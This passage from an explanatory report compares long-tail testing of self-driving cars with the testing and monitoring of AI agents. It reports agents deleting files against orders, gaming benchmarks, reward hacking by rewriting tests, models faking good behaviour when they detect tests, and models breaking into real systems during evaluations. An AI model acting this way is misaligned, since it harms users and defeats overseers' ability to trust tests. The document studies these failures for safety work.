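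Researchers disagree about what belongs in the long tail. According to Rao, Liao and colleagues (2026) in *SAIL*, some mean situations that are rare, others mean those that a model predicts badly, and others mean those with a high risk of collision. An aeroplane parked beside a road is rare but easy to deal with, whereas a left turn across fast traffic is common and can be fatal, so a filter for risk would keep the turn but not the aeroplane, and a filter for rarity would do the opposite. Under Koopman's definition, either one is an edge case only if the training data lacks it. For Waymo's measure of rarity, Xu and colleagues had the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro score clips using instructions that also mentioned complexity and risk.

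Rao and colleagues combine three measures: prediction error, time to collision and how complicated a road user's movement is. Their method reduced prediction error on the hardest 1% of cases by up to 28.8% compared with earlier methods, but forecasting other people's movements is only part of driving safely.

### How well text queries work

*RefAV* (Davidson, Ramanan and Peri, 2025) introduces a public test of methods for searching driving records by text description. It pairs 10,000 descriptions with 1,000 recorded drives of 15 to 20 seconds each from Argoverse 2, a public driving dataset. One description is of a vehicle turning left across the recording car's path in the rain. A search method has to detect whether this happens in a given drive and, if so, mark the right vehicle at the right moments.

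RefProg uses a language model to translate a description of a situation into a short program. The program combines ready-made functions, such as "turning" and "changing lanes". It runs on tracks, which are the paths that perception software has worked out for every object. To find cars that accelerate while changing lanes, the program keeps those that pass the tests for accelerating and changing lanes at the same time.

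The main score, HOTA-Temporal, runs from 0 to 100. It rewards a method for finding the right objects and following each one without confusing it with another, and it counts only the moments when the description holds. The conference version, *RefAV* (2026), reports these results:

| Method, on the 2025 test | Score |
|---|---|
| Keep every object of the type that the description names | 19.2 |
| GPT-5, with tracks and a map but no ready-made functions | 37.2 |
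| RefProg | 50.1 |
| Best entry in the 2025 competition | 53.4 |
| RefProg, with the dataset's reference tracks instead of computed ones | 64.8 |

Better tracks add about 15 points, so perception errors explain that much of the shortfall. The other 35 points must come mainly from errors in turning a sentence into a program. Language models often reversed relationships, for example by looking for a car behind bicycles when the description was of bicycles in front of a car. A program for "car following a bicyclist" also picked out cars and bicycles heading in opposite directions. People spent 200 hours correcting such errors in the test itself, at about three minutes per definition.

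The organisers made the 2026 test harder. The *RefAV* project page lists 600 visual events, up from 120, and every description now has both drives that match and drives that don't. The RefProg baseline scored 26.27 and the winning team 38.50, according to the leaderboard in *Claude Code-Driving Scenario Mining for the Argoverse 2 Challenge* (Deng, Xue and colleagues, 2026). Scores fell from 2025 because the test changed. Deng and colleagues had a coding agent look up the functions, write the program and pass it to a second session for review, and scored 27.91, barely above the baseline.

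*AutoMine Solution for AV2 2026 Scenario Mining Challenge* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the third-placed entry, which scored 36.38. The team's largest gain, about seven points on the validation drives, came from functions that average over several frames and let a model look at the camera images. Another 2.5 points came from running each program on real drives and having the language model repair it based on the results. The team also had to forbid the language model from swapping near-synonyms such as "stopped" and "parked", because a stopped car may not be parked.

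Cao and colleagues came first on a simpler measure, balanced accuracy, with 77.21. This is the average of the share of matching moments that a method finds and the share of non-matching moments that it rejects. Random guessing scores 50. If both shares were 77% and an engineer were looking for something that occurs in one of every 10,000 moments, the method would wrongly flag about 2,300 of the others. The engineer would watch about 3,000 false alarms for each real case the method found. This problem doesn't show up in the test because the events described are far more common in its drives than in ordinary driving.

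Davidson and colleagues consider their method too slow for real-world use. According to the project page, one fully equipped car produces about 4 terabytes of data an hour. At that rate, a fleet driving 4 million miles a week at an average of 20 mph would produce about 800 petabytes a week. A company is unlikely to keep all of it, so some triggers have to run in the car, and any clip they don't save can't be searched later with a new query.

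### Why more ordinary miles do little

Waymo's trial shows that most miles contain little that is new. Mobileye's Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) make the stronger claim in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* that ordinary miles can obscure the lessons of rare ones.

Their argument concerns a neural network that adjusts itself slightly after each training example. Let p be the share of examples that show one particular rare situation and T the total number of examples. The rare examples all push the network the same way, so their combined effect grows as p × T. The common examples push it too, because ordinary driving often allows several good choices while a recording shows only one. These pushes cancel on average, but they leave a random drift that grows as √(T/d), where d is the number of dimensions in the input. The network learns the rare situation only once the first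 effect outgrows the second, which requires roughly

T ≥ 1 / (d × p²)

A situation ten times rarer therefore needs a hundred times as many examples.

The next step is to assume how rare the situations are. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua use a Zipf distribution, in which the i-th most common rare situation has a frequency proportional to i^(−β). A smaller β means a heavier tail. Let ε be the combined frequency of all the situations that the network has not yet learned, which stands for its error. For a fixed d, the examples needed then grow as

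T ∝ ε^(−2β/(β−1))

With β = 1.25 the exponent is −10. Turned round, error falls as T^(−0.1), and this is the source of the 0.1.

The exponent measures how fast the error falls as training examples accumulate, and does not directly measure crashes per mile. It implies that halving the error takes 2^10, or 1,024, times as many examples. A tenfold reduction takes 10 billion times as many, and a hundredfold reduction 10^20 times as many, the figure Mobileye gives. A company with 270 million miles of records, adding 4 million a week, would need more than 1,300 years to collect 1,024 times as many miles.

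These numbers depend heavily on β. If β is 2, the exponent is 0.25 and halving the error takes only 16 times the data. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua picked 1.25 as an example of a heavy tail and did not measure β on roads. Their value gives an exponent near the one they quote for language models. Noise explains only part of the need for data. If a network had to see each situation just once, T would be about 1/p, and with β at 1.25 halving the error would still take 32 times the data.

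The construction also makes the pessimistic assumption that the right answer for each rare situation is independent of the others, so learning one doesn't help the network with the next. On real roads, a system that has learned to stop for a fallen cyclist has probably learned something about fallen motorcyclists. The proof covers a network with a single hidden layer, and the claim that deeper networks do worse is a conjecture.

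This argument comes from a company and favours its products. The same two people, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, argued in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (2016) that training one network to do the whole driving task can need exponentially more examples than dividing the task into parts. The 2026 essay gives a good reason to expect diminishing returns, but the 0.1 comes from the distribution they assumed.

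The same formula shows why mining helps. T depends on p², so if a rare situation is ten times as common in the training set, teaching it takes a hundredth as many examples. But mining can only find events that are already in the archive. An event that occurs once in 10 million miles will appear about 27 times in 270 million miles, and a company that needs more examples has to generate scenes artificially.

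### Mobileye's automated search

In May 2026 Mobileye announced Meteor, a set of AI agents that do the work of a data analyst (*Diagnosing the long tail*, 2026). *Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) explains how it works. First, a model that interprets images writes about 120 words on every clip in the archive and scores the clip for visibility, rarity and complexity. Meteor then takes a mistake by the driving software and proposes a cause. In one example, the software seemed to need a visible head, torso and legs before it gave a person enough weight. Meteor turned this proposed cause into queries such as "torso visible, no legs" and "feet hidden by car hood", retrieved matching clips and ran the driving software on them. If the errors on those clips are significantly worse than average, Meteor accepts the proposed cause and sends clips from the group to training.

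This check is the most useful part of the design, since it shows whether one odd clip stands for a whole class. It also changes the aim of training. Ordinary training minimises the average error, to which a fallen motorcyclist contributes almost nothing even if the software gets every such case wrong. Mobileye instead wants to minimise the error on the worst class:

minimise over models [ maximum over scenarios ( average error within the scenario ) ]

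Averaging within each class keeps a single mislabelled clip from dominating.

The weak point is naming a class. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua define a reproducible error as a scenario that Meteor can name, and Mobileye sets aside "black swans", combinations so unusual that nobody could realistically train for them. Whether a failure counts as a reproducible error or a black swan depends on how broadly someone describes it. The whole sequence of the Cruise crash looks like a black swan, but "the car moves off after hitting a person" is a class that engineers can search for and test. Mobileye's announcement gives no scores, so outsiders cannot tell whether Meteor finds more than a good engineer would using a search tool.

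### What a scenario is in an agent's transcript

An agent's transcript is the counterpart of a driving log. It contains the user's messages, the model's output, and every tool call with its result. A scenario is a sequence of events in the transcript that somebody can describe. For the office agent that deleted files after losing the manager's order, the user forbids an action, the software condenses the conversation, and the agent performs the action although nobody has lifted the ban. An ordinary program can find the condensing and the deletion exactly, because the software logs both. Only recognising the user's sentence as a ban requires a language model.

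Much of this is easier with agent logs than with driving records. The transcript can hold the exact text that the model received, so the search doesn't depend on perception software. RefProg with reference tracks is a similar case, and its score of 64.8 shows that badly translated queries remain a problem even when the records are clean. Storage is also cheap. If the hypothetical fleet of 10,000 instances completes 100,000 tasks a day and each transcript takes up a megabyte, a day's records come to 100 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. The company could keep everything and search this year's logs next year, when it has new questions.

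It could also replay a failure. Engineers would load the transcript up to the moment before the deletion and run the model from there many times to measure how often it makes the same deletion. They would also need a copy of the shared drive as it stood at that moment, which a text-only log doesn't contain.

The driving triggers carry over with their blind spots:

| Trigger in driving | Counterpart in agent logs | What it misses |
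|---|---|---|
| Human takeover | The user interrupts, corrects or undoes the agent's work | Mistakes that nobody noticed, and tasks that run unattended |
| Disagreement between sensors or models | A second model reads the transcript and chooses a different action | Blind spots that both models share |
| High prediction error | A command fails or returns something unexpected | Harmful commands that work exactly as intended |
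| Text query | A search for a described behaviour | Failures that nobody has thought to describe |

The third row is a particular problem for agents, because a command that deletes the wrong folder usually succeeds and the log shows no error.

False alarms are a problem in agent logs too. For the deletion that happens once in 50 million steps, or once in 250,000 tasks, a language model that read every transcript and wrongly flagged 1% of them would raise about 2,500 false alarms for each real case. If an ordinary program first picked out the tasks in which the agent deleted something from a shared folder, say one in 500, the language model would read only 500 transcripts for each real case and raise about five false alarms. For the same reason, Waymo's researchers narrowed their logs before people reviewed them.

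### Grouping conversations, and what the groups leave out

Developers already analyse large numbers of conversations automatically. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to study how people use its Claude models without having staff read their conversations. A language model summarises features of each conversation, such as its topic. Software converts each summary into a list of numbers and uses these to group similar summaries. The language model then names the groups and arranges them into a hierarchy. Analysts see the groups and their sizes. Anthropic used this method to find a network of accounts producing search-engine spam, which was hard to detect from any single conversation.

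Clio works better for common patterns than for rare ones. To protect privacy, it discards groups that contain too few conversations or users, so it would discard a failure that has happened only three times. Summaries also lose detail. For example, "The user asked for help tidying a shared drive" describes both the run that went well and the run that deleted the accounts.

Searching logs for particular behaviours can reveal problems that success rates don't show. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) used language models to inspect the logs of agents on standard tests. They found that some agents searched the web for the test itself instead of solving the task, and some misused credit cards in flight-booking exercises. However, these were test runs, and the researchers had every log.

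Real agent use is harder to observe. For its 2026 study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its own programming agent. For agents other companies built on its models, it analysed single tool calls and could not reconstruct the sequences they formed. A language model classified about 0.8% of those calls as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but it used only the text of the calls and had no access to those companies' systems. At that rate, a fleet taking 20 million steps a day would still take 160,000 irreversible actions, enough to make irreversibility a useful first filter.

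In the office agent's scenario, the order, the condensing and the deletion occur at different steps, so searching single calls is not enough. A robotaxi company owns its cars and their recordings, but an agent's transcript may belong to a customer, contain other people's letters and medical records, and fall under a contract that forbids the developer to keep it. Customers can search their own logs, but a failure that happens once to each of a thousand customers will look like bad luck to each of them. The developer could send customers the search program and collect only counts, or transcripts they agree to share.

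Harm can also appear after the log has ended. A car's sensors usually register a collision as it happens, but when an agent sends a contract with a wrong figure, the transcript ends with a confirmation and the loss appears months later in somebody else's accounts. The trigger then has to come from outside the log, through a complaint, a refund or a request to restore a backup, and somebody has to match it to the right run. If the company deletes transcripts after 30 days and the accountant finds the error at the end of the year, the company will no longer have the transcript to search.

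## Can simulation supply the rare cases that ordinary operation does not?

Searching records finds only situations that a car has already met and someone has saved. To test a car on anything else, a company has to create the situation, which it can do in simulation without endangering anyone. According to Waymo, its software had driven billions of miles in simulation by February 2026, when its cars had driven nearly 200 million miles on real roads.

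### From replayed drives to generated worlds

Log replay, the simplest kind of simulation, plays back a recorded drive with new software controlling the car. Everyone else on the road repeats their recorded movements, whatever the software does. If the car brakes earlier than it did in the recording, a van behind may hit it, although a real driver would have slowed down. Replay is therefore most believable early on, before the software departs from the recording.

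An engineer can also edit a log, for example by adding a pedestrian, turning day into night or sending the car along another route. Waymo uses such edits to test whether a car that gave way could safely have gone first. Many simulators rebuild the scene from the recorded images, which limits how far the simulated car can move from its original path, because the cameras did not record everything around it, such as the far side of a parked van.

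In closed-loop simulation, the driving system's actions change what happens next, so other road users have to react. Simulators often move them by simple rules, such as keeping a set distance from the vehicle ahead. A rule like that will not produce a man who walks into the road to pick up a parcel he has dropped. In *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, Gu, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead use a language model to play some of the road users, each with a role and an aim. Every two seconds, the model receives a description of each one's surroundings and chooses an action, which the simulator turns into movement. They built more than 230 scenarios this way, including some in which a traffic officer gives orders.

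On the scenarios that tested for collisions, the best of eight driving programs scored 0.774 out of 1 for safety, and a simple car-following rule scored 0.507. Scenarios that depend on understanding, such as obeying an officer, showed a trade-off between respecting constraints and making progress. When a language model advised the car-following rule, the penalty for breaking such constraints barely changed, from 0.574 to 0.561. When the researchers also let the model order stops, the penalty fell to 0.146, but the car's progress dropped from 0.600 to 0.395.

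The simulated people did not behave quite like real ones. In checks on ten types of scenario, they did what their instructions required 89% of the time. They moved at an average of 2.04 metres per second, about twice the 0.97 in the real recordings, though their errands may explain part of the difference. Live simulation was also slow, taking 15.1 hours for the scenarios that needed it. The collision scenarios took 1.5 hours because the researchers saved the people's movements once and replayed them for every driving program. The pedestrians in those tests therefore did not react to the car, which is a long-standing weakness of log replay.

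The newest simulators generate the whole scene. The Waymo World Model builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D environments and was trained on a far wider range of video than Waymo's cars have recorded. Engineers describe a scene in words, and the model produces camera images with matching lidar data (distances measured by laser). Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it. The company can also convert ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what its own car would sense in that scene. Waymo's announcement gives no figures for how closely a car's behaviour in these simulations matches its behaviour on the road.

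### Making crashes common without losing count

Simulation can show how a car responds to a rare event, such as an elephant on the road. But to estimate how often a fleet will crash, a company has to simulate situations in the proportions they occur in ordinary traffic, and crashes are then as rare in the simulation as they are on the road.

Suppose a crash happens in one of every million simulated drives. If engineers expect k crashes, the actual count typically varies by about √k, so the relative error is about 1/√k. Reducing the error to 10% takes 100 crashes, or 100 million drives. Importance sampling reduces the number of drives needed. The engineers change the simulated traffic so that the crash is 10,000 times more likely, or one in 100 drives, and they see about 100 crashes in 10,000 drives. They then count each one as a ten-thousandth of a crash, which brings the estimate back to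 one in a million.

In practice the correction differs from drive to drive. Let P(x) be the probability of a drive x in ordinary traffic and q(x) its probability in the altered traffic. The estimate from n altered drives is

crash rate ≈ (1/n) × sum over drives of [ crash(x) × P(x)/q(x) ]

where crash(x) is 1 if the drive ends in a crash and 0 if it does not. The ratio P(x)/q(x) is the weight of the drive, and uneven weights make the estimate unstable. If 99 crashes each have a weight of 1/100,000 and one has a weight of 1/10, that single crash supplies 99% of the total. Weights also multiply over time, because each is a product of one ratio for every moment of the drive. With ratios of 2 or a half, 20 moments are enough to produce weights anywhere from a million to a millionth.

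The altered traffic must also be able to produce every crash that ordinary traffic can. If it cannot produce some kind of crash, the total omits that kind, and nothing in the result shows the omission.

*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018), an early paper on this approach, estimates the probability that a measure of safety falls below a threshold in ordinary traffic. The paper explains that it does this instead of trying to prove that a car drives correctly because "correctly" has no settled definition. For example, if a car runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck, whether it drove correctly depends on how much it endangered anyone nearby and on whether the rules forbid running the light outright.

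Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, kept the weights manageable by rarely altering how the surrounding vehicles behave. These vehicles mostly drive as human drivers do in recorded traffic. At a critical moment, a neural network sets the probability that the most dangerously placed vehicle makes a hostile move, such as cutting in. The ratio stays at 1 everywhere else.

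The same rarity makes that network hard to train, as Liu and Feng (2024) describe in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*. As in Mobileye's argument about ordinary miles, the common examples mostly add noise. If only one moment in a million carries information about crashes, then under the paper's assumptions the variance of the network's average correction is at least a million times what the informative moments alone would give. Dropping the uninformative moments removes most of the noise without changing the average. In one experiment, Feng and colleagues discarded 99.3% of all time steps this way.

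Liu and Feng add that the problem grows as a system improves, because a safer car supplies fewer dangerous moments to learn from. They also argue that people discussing the long tail focus too much on the shape of the distribution, since rarity itself is the obstacle. That seems right for training a network, but the shape still matters to a developer who fixes faults one at a time, as Koopman's example of 100 kinds of surprise versus 100,000 showed.

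Someone still has to define which moments are critical. Feng and colleagues used the chance of a crash within a short time, such as the next second. If that measure overlooks a danger, the method could discard it along with the uneventful driving. The table shows how many tests they needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%.

| Test | Ordinary simulated traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
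|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m drives | 190 million | 91,000 | About 2,100 times |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km drives | 1.7 million | 1,800 | About 940 times |
| Roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | About 2,400 times |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | About 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | About 180,000 times |

The last two rows are from tests in which a real Lincoln running open-source driving software drove on a physical track while a computer placed virtual vehicles around it. In the first row, crashes were about 20,000 times as frequent in the trained traffic as in ordinary simulated traffic, but because the weights were uneven, the number of tests fell only about 2,100-fold.

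Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that on average they equal the estimates from the simulator's own ordinary traffic. The estimates can be unbiased in this sense even if the simulated traffic does not resemble real traffic. The researchers varied the surrounding vehicles and the shape of the road but left out factors such as weather. A simulator like theirs could run indefinitely without producing the Cruise crash, in which another car threw a pedestrian into the robotaxi's path.

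*Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He et al., 2025) expresses the true risk as an average over scenarios that depend on how the vehicle and its surroundings behave. A simulation replaces both behaviors with estimates, and errors in those estimates may make the risk look smaller than it is. The paper calls for developers to prove that the risk is below a stated threshold, which is a lower bar than proving that a car never fails. Such a proof would still need a reliable description of the world.

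### What the long-tail tests of 2026 found

Driving programs often do well in simulation because developers trained them on the test scenarios. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) measured how much this matters in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, using 100 pairs of short routes. The routes in each pair share the same road and traffic, but one contains a change that CARLA's standard scenarios lack, such as an animal crossing where a pedestrian normally would. The changes fall into 17 new classes.

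The success rate of seven learned driving programs fell by an average of 22.8% on the changed routes. In one class of test, a wall blocked the road, usually with a full-size picture of a road printed on it, and the four strongest programs went from nearly perfect scores to zero. Poor vision cannot explain all of the failures, because PlanT 2.0, which receives the exact position of every object from the simulator, still lost 69.5% of its score on fully blocked roads. Another program correctly detected a vehicle across its path and still planned to drive at full speed. A rule-based driver with inside information from the simulator completed 95.3% of the changed routes, so the tests were passable.

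Gerstenecker and colleagues do not claim that these scores carry over to real roads. The drop still shows that a high score on familiar scenarios can come from learning patterns specific to the simulator. Agent developers run the same risk if they train a model on tasks that later appear in its tests.

*AutoAgent0* (October 2026) reported that three driving programs scored better on Fail2Drive, without retraining, when added software checked each planned path before the car followed it and looked for an alternative if the path seemed unsafe. Most of the newly completed routes had previously ended in collisions. But the team also added detectors for pedestrians and static obstacles for this test, so part of the gain may come from the team knowing what the test contained.

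A test also needs a way to tell good driving from bad. Simulated traffic often yields too readily, so a program can push in, avoid a collision and earn a high mark. In *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge whether a program's planned path added any danger compared with an expert driver's path in 151 of the rare-situation clips that Waymo published. They judged that 65% of the paths from one leading program added danger, and 51% from another. The program with the worse result had stayed closer to the expert's path on average. Distance alone is a poor measure of safety because a metre of difference may be harmless on one side and put the car in front of a truck on the other.

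Waymo's own rating score draws on expert judgements, but 40% of the paths in its top-scoring tenth still added a danger. These percentages are much higher than any crash rate would be, because Sun and colleagues told people to mark every plausible risk, including ones that might develop later.

### When to believe a simulator

Engineers can check a conventional simulator piece by piece, for instance by comparing its braking distances with a real car's. They can't do this with a generated world, which has no such parts, and nobody has a recording of the elephant to compare it with. Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* that testers must examine the simulator before accepting its results.

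Their main worry is the data that such models learn from. Recorded drives show what followed from the actions that drivers usually took. A program under test may do something drivers almost never do, such as moving off with a person under the car, and the model then has to guess what happens next. Oefinger and colleagues propose five levels of evidence:

- The generated world looks right.
- It responds to the car's actions.
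- Its makers state the conditions within which its responses match reality, and it detects and refuses anything outside them.
- Testers can tell whether a failure came from the simulator or from the car.
- Within the stated conditions, results in the simulator agree with results in reality.

They applied parts of the first three levels to two driving models, Vista and Epona. The model that produced better-looking video followed the car's actions less accurately, so a convincing video is poor evidence that a test was sound.

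*Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) ran the same driving program on original camera images and on simulated versions of them. The planned positions four seconds ahead differed by a median of 0.15 metres, and the choice to go or stop matched on 99.0% of images. This suggests that using simulated images did little harm. However, the comparison needs an original image, so it cannot cover a scene that never happened, and disagreement on 1% of images leaves room for errors far more frequent than the crashes a company wants to count.

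*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes another check, which is to swap a generated view for a reconstructed one while keeping the traffic, physics and driving program the same. Any difference in the driving then comes from the view. If the driving is the same with both views, they could still share an error about the road.

### Invented workplaces for agents

Simulation should be easier for agents than for self-driving cars in one respect, because an agent's surroundings already consist largely of text and software. A developer can give the agent a copy of a file system, a fake email account and a language model that plays the user, without having to render physical conditions such as rain. The difficult part is imitating what people and organisations do.

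In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool that does much of this automatically. According to *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), an auditor model creates the scenario, the target is the model under test, and a judge model scores the result. For the office agent, a tester might instruct the auditor, "Find out whether the target keeps deleting files after the user has told it to stop." The auditor writes the target's standing instructions, invents a shared drive and plays the manager. When the target asks for a list of files, the auditor makes one up. The auditor can normally return to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different approach.

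*Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that Anthropic had used Petri on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that Meridian Labs, a non-profit, took over the tool's development in May 2026. According to Anthropic's *Petri*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, used an early version in its tests of Sonnet 4.5.

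An auditor looks for trouble much as Feng and colleagues' hostile drivers do, and it can find in an afternoon what might take months to appear in ordinary use. But it has no equivalent of the weight P(x)/q(x), because nobody knows how often a real manager would create the situation the auditor invented. If the target misbehaves in 30 of 100 audits, the developer learns that such behaviour is possible and perhaps what provokes it, but cannot convert the 30% into failures per million real tasks. Jones and colleagues' method, described in the second section, does give a forecast, because it starts from a sample that is supposed to match real use.

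The percentage also depends on the auditor. *Audit tools of the trade* finds that how often an auditor provokes a behaviour can depend on the outside material it is given. A drop from one model to the next is therefore hard to interpret if the testers changed that material in between.

The auditor's imitation of a user may also introduce error. Gu and colleagues were able to compare their simulated pedestrians with recorded ones, and found that the simulated pedestrians moved twice as fast. To do the same for simulated managers, a developer would have to compare whole conversations, including how often people change their minds, leave out a detail or stop replying.

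### Tests built from past conversations

A developer can reuse real conversations instead of inventing users. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The researchers take conversations that people had with an earlier model and remove identifying details. They keep the beginning of each conversation fixed, have the new model write the next response, and count how often it shows an undesired behaviour. Because the conversations come from actual use, the sample contains different kinds of request in roughly their real proportions, unlike a set of conversations invented by an auditor.

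OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents the method as a supplement to the company's targeted tests. In a study of GPT-5.4, the researchers compared forecasts with what happened after release. In their summary, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release*, they call the forecasts informative and single out the categories of behaviour whose rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the simulation predicted error trends correctly 92% of the time in tests with GPT-5 models.

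That is the most direct evidence here that a test before release can predict behaviour after it. But if a trend means only a rise or a fall, guessing would be right about half the time. A correct direction also doesn't give the rate, so a developer could know that accidental deletions will become more common without knowing whether to expect two a year or two a day.

The method resembles log replay and has the same weakness. The new model writes only the next response in a conversation that the old model shaped. That may be enough to test whether a chatbot gives a bad answer. But an agent does its harm over many steps, and once it issues a different command from the old one, the recorded result no longer applies. To continue the test, the developer needs a working copy of the shared drive or a model that generates the drive's output, which has the same problems as a generated world.

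Past conversations also leave out whatever people have not yet asked for. Replaying them does not make rare failures more frequent, so a developer hoping to catch the deletion that happens once in 50 million steps would need as many steps as in any other test. Importance sampling could reduce that number if the developer knew which conversations to favour and by how much.

### When the model recognises the test

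Driving software may respond to odd-looking pixels in a simulator, but it has no reason to behave better when it is being tested. A language model can notice signs of a test, such as a suspiciously tidy company or a file called "secret_plan", and act differently. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. Anthropic describes the worst case as a scheming model that fakes good behaviour whenever it suspects a test, so that auditors consistently underestimate the risk.

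An agent that behaves better when it recognises a test may fail more often in real work than its test results suggest. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 test tasks without a harmful act. By the rule of three, its failure rate is probably below 0.3%. But if it recognised 900 of the tasks as tests and always behaved well when it did, only the other 100 are evidence about real work, and the limit rises to 3%. Developers usually can't make this correction because they don't know how many tests the agent recognised. Testers can count how often some models write that they think they are in a test, but a model may also recognise a test without writing so.

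Developers have mostly responded by making the tests more realistic. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (January 2026) added 70 new scenarios and measures against evaluation awareness. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI built a version of Petri that imitates a coding agent at work inside an AI company.

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), a joint project that included AISI and Anthropic, tested two further methods. In one, a critique step revises what the auditor writes to make it more realistic. In the other, the target runs inside an actual coding-agent program, so its instructions and tools are real. The researchers started with the 181 scenario instructions that came with Petri 2.0, removed 32 that did not suit the experiment, and drew 50 of the rest at random. Audits ran for up to 30 turns, and the auditor could not go back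 and try again.

*Improving Audit Realism with Inference-Time Compute* reports that the two methods together tripled the "realism win rate", which, judging by its name, is the share of comparisons in which a judge finds the audit more realistic than a real session. The target model also said unprompted much less often that it was in a test. Further rounds of critique improved the results more. The model can recognise a test without saying so, so fewer remarks could mean that it recognises fewer tests or that it mentions fewer of the ones it recognises.

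An Anthropic experiment suggests that audits are still far from matching real use. When researchers gave the auditor real instructions, tool definitions and code, the average realism win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. These audits looked for reward hacking, in which a model passes a test without doing the task, for example by rewriting the test so that it always passes. The rate of reward hacking did not change significantly.

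That result has two possible explanations. The models may have hacked just as often whether or not the setting looked real, in which case the earlier audits were better evidence than their poor realism suggested. Or the models may still have recognised the improved audits as tests, so the experiment never reached the conditions under which their behaviour would change. The 32.8% rate does not rule out the second explanation. Running the same tasks in increasingly realistic settings and looking for a trend would help to distinguish the two.

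Past conversations contain few of the signs that reveal an invented company is fake. They don't fully solve the problem for agents, though, because if a sandbox has to make up the reply to a new command, that reply can reveal the simulation.

### When the test reaches real systems

A car in a simulator cannot reach a real street, but an AI agent in a sandbox can reach real servers if the test is misconfigured, because it issues the same commands as it would at work. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. A count of incidents in deployment would have missed this harm, because those agents had not been released to customers.

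The two problems can make each other worse. A model may treat a real company's server as part of the exercise if it thinks it is being tested, or behave more carefully than usual with a dummy system if it thinks the system is real. More realistic tests also tend to need real tools and sometimes a real internet connection, which give the model more ways out. Developers therefore need to enforce the limits outside the model, for example by blocking network traffic from the sandbox, and check before each run that the block works. Telling the agent to stay inside the test is not enough, because it might lose or misread the instruction.

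## What did counting disengagements measure, and what would the count be for agents?

Outsiders seldom see the results of companies' log searches, simulations and audits. For years, California's count of disengagements was the public's main guide to how self-driving cars performed in tests. A disengagement is when automated driving switches off or a test driver takes over. Claims Journal (2020) described the state's figures as the only standardised measure of the technology available to the US public, and reported that the companies filing them questioned their value. Developers of AI agents have begun to publish similar figures, so the objections to California's count matter for them too.

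### What companies reported

Any company with a permit to test self-driving cars on California roads had to send the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) a yearly report covering December to November. The report listed the miles driven in autonomous mode, the number of disengagements, and where and in what conditions they happened. According to The Robot Report, the DMV moved to suspend Pegasus Technology Holdings' permit after the company filed no report for 2023.

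The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) gives the legal definition of a disengagement. The term covered cases where the autonomous mode switched off after the technology failed, or where safe operation required the test driver to take control immediately. For a car with no driver, it meant switching off the system because the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public required it.

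Journalists usually divided the miles by the disengagements and ranked the companies. Waymo drove more than 11,000 miles per disengagement in 2018, according to Automotive Fleet. Crowe (2021), in *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing*, reported 29,945 miles per disengagement for Waymo in 2020 and 28,520 for Cruise. Less than three years after those results, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. Miles per disengagement could hardly have revealed that fault, which lay in what the car did after a collision, when a test driver would normally have taken over.

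A company's score could also change sharply for reasons that outsiders could not determine. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, reported that the self-driving company Nuro had 103 disengagements in 210,544 miles in 2024 and 244 in 157,561 miles in 2025, so its distance per disengagement fell from 2,044 miles to 646. The group took this as a bad sign for the robotaxi service Nuro was planning with Uber and Lucid. The software may have got worse, but Nuro may also have moved its tests to harder streets or told its drivers to step in sooner.

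### How the safer company can score worse

The Robot Report noted that each company had to determine for itself what a disengagement was. If a car hesitated behind a double-parked van and the test driver steered round it, one company might decide that safety required the takeover and another that the driver did it as a courtesy to the traffic behind. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for the 2026 rules adds to the confusion by describing the old requirement as covering any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones, which is wider than the legal definition.

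The count also gave every event the same weight. In October 2021, a small rounding error caused the software in a Pony.ai test car to flag the car's position as wrong. The system shut down, and within 2.5 seconds the car hit a street sign. In a disengagement total, that shutdown would count the same as a driver taking over early at a busy crossing.

The choice of roads could distort the score even more. Suppose two companies each drive 100,000 test miles. Company A's car is twice as good as Company B's both downtown and elsewhere, but A does most of its testing downtown.

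| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Suburban miles | 20,000 | 90,000 |
| Suburban disengagements | 1 | 9 |
| Downtown miles | 80,000 | 10,000 |
| Downtown disengagements | 40 | 10 |
| Miles per disengagement on all roads | 2,439 | 5,263 |

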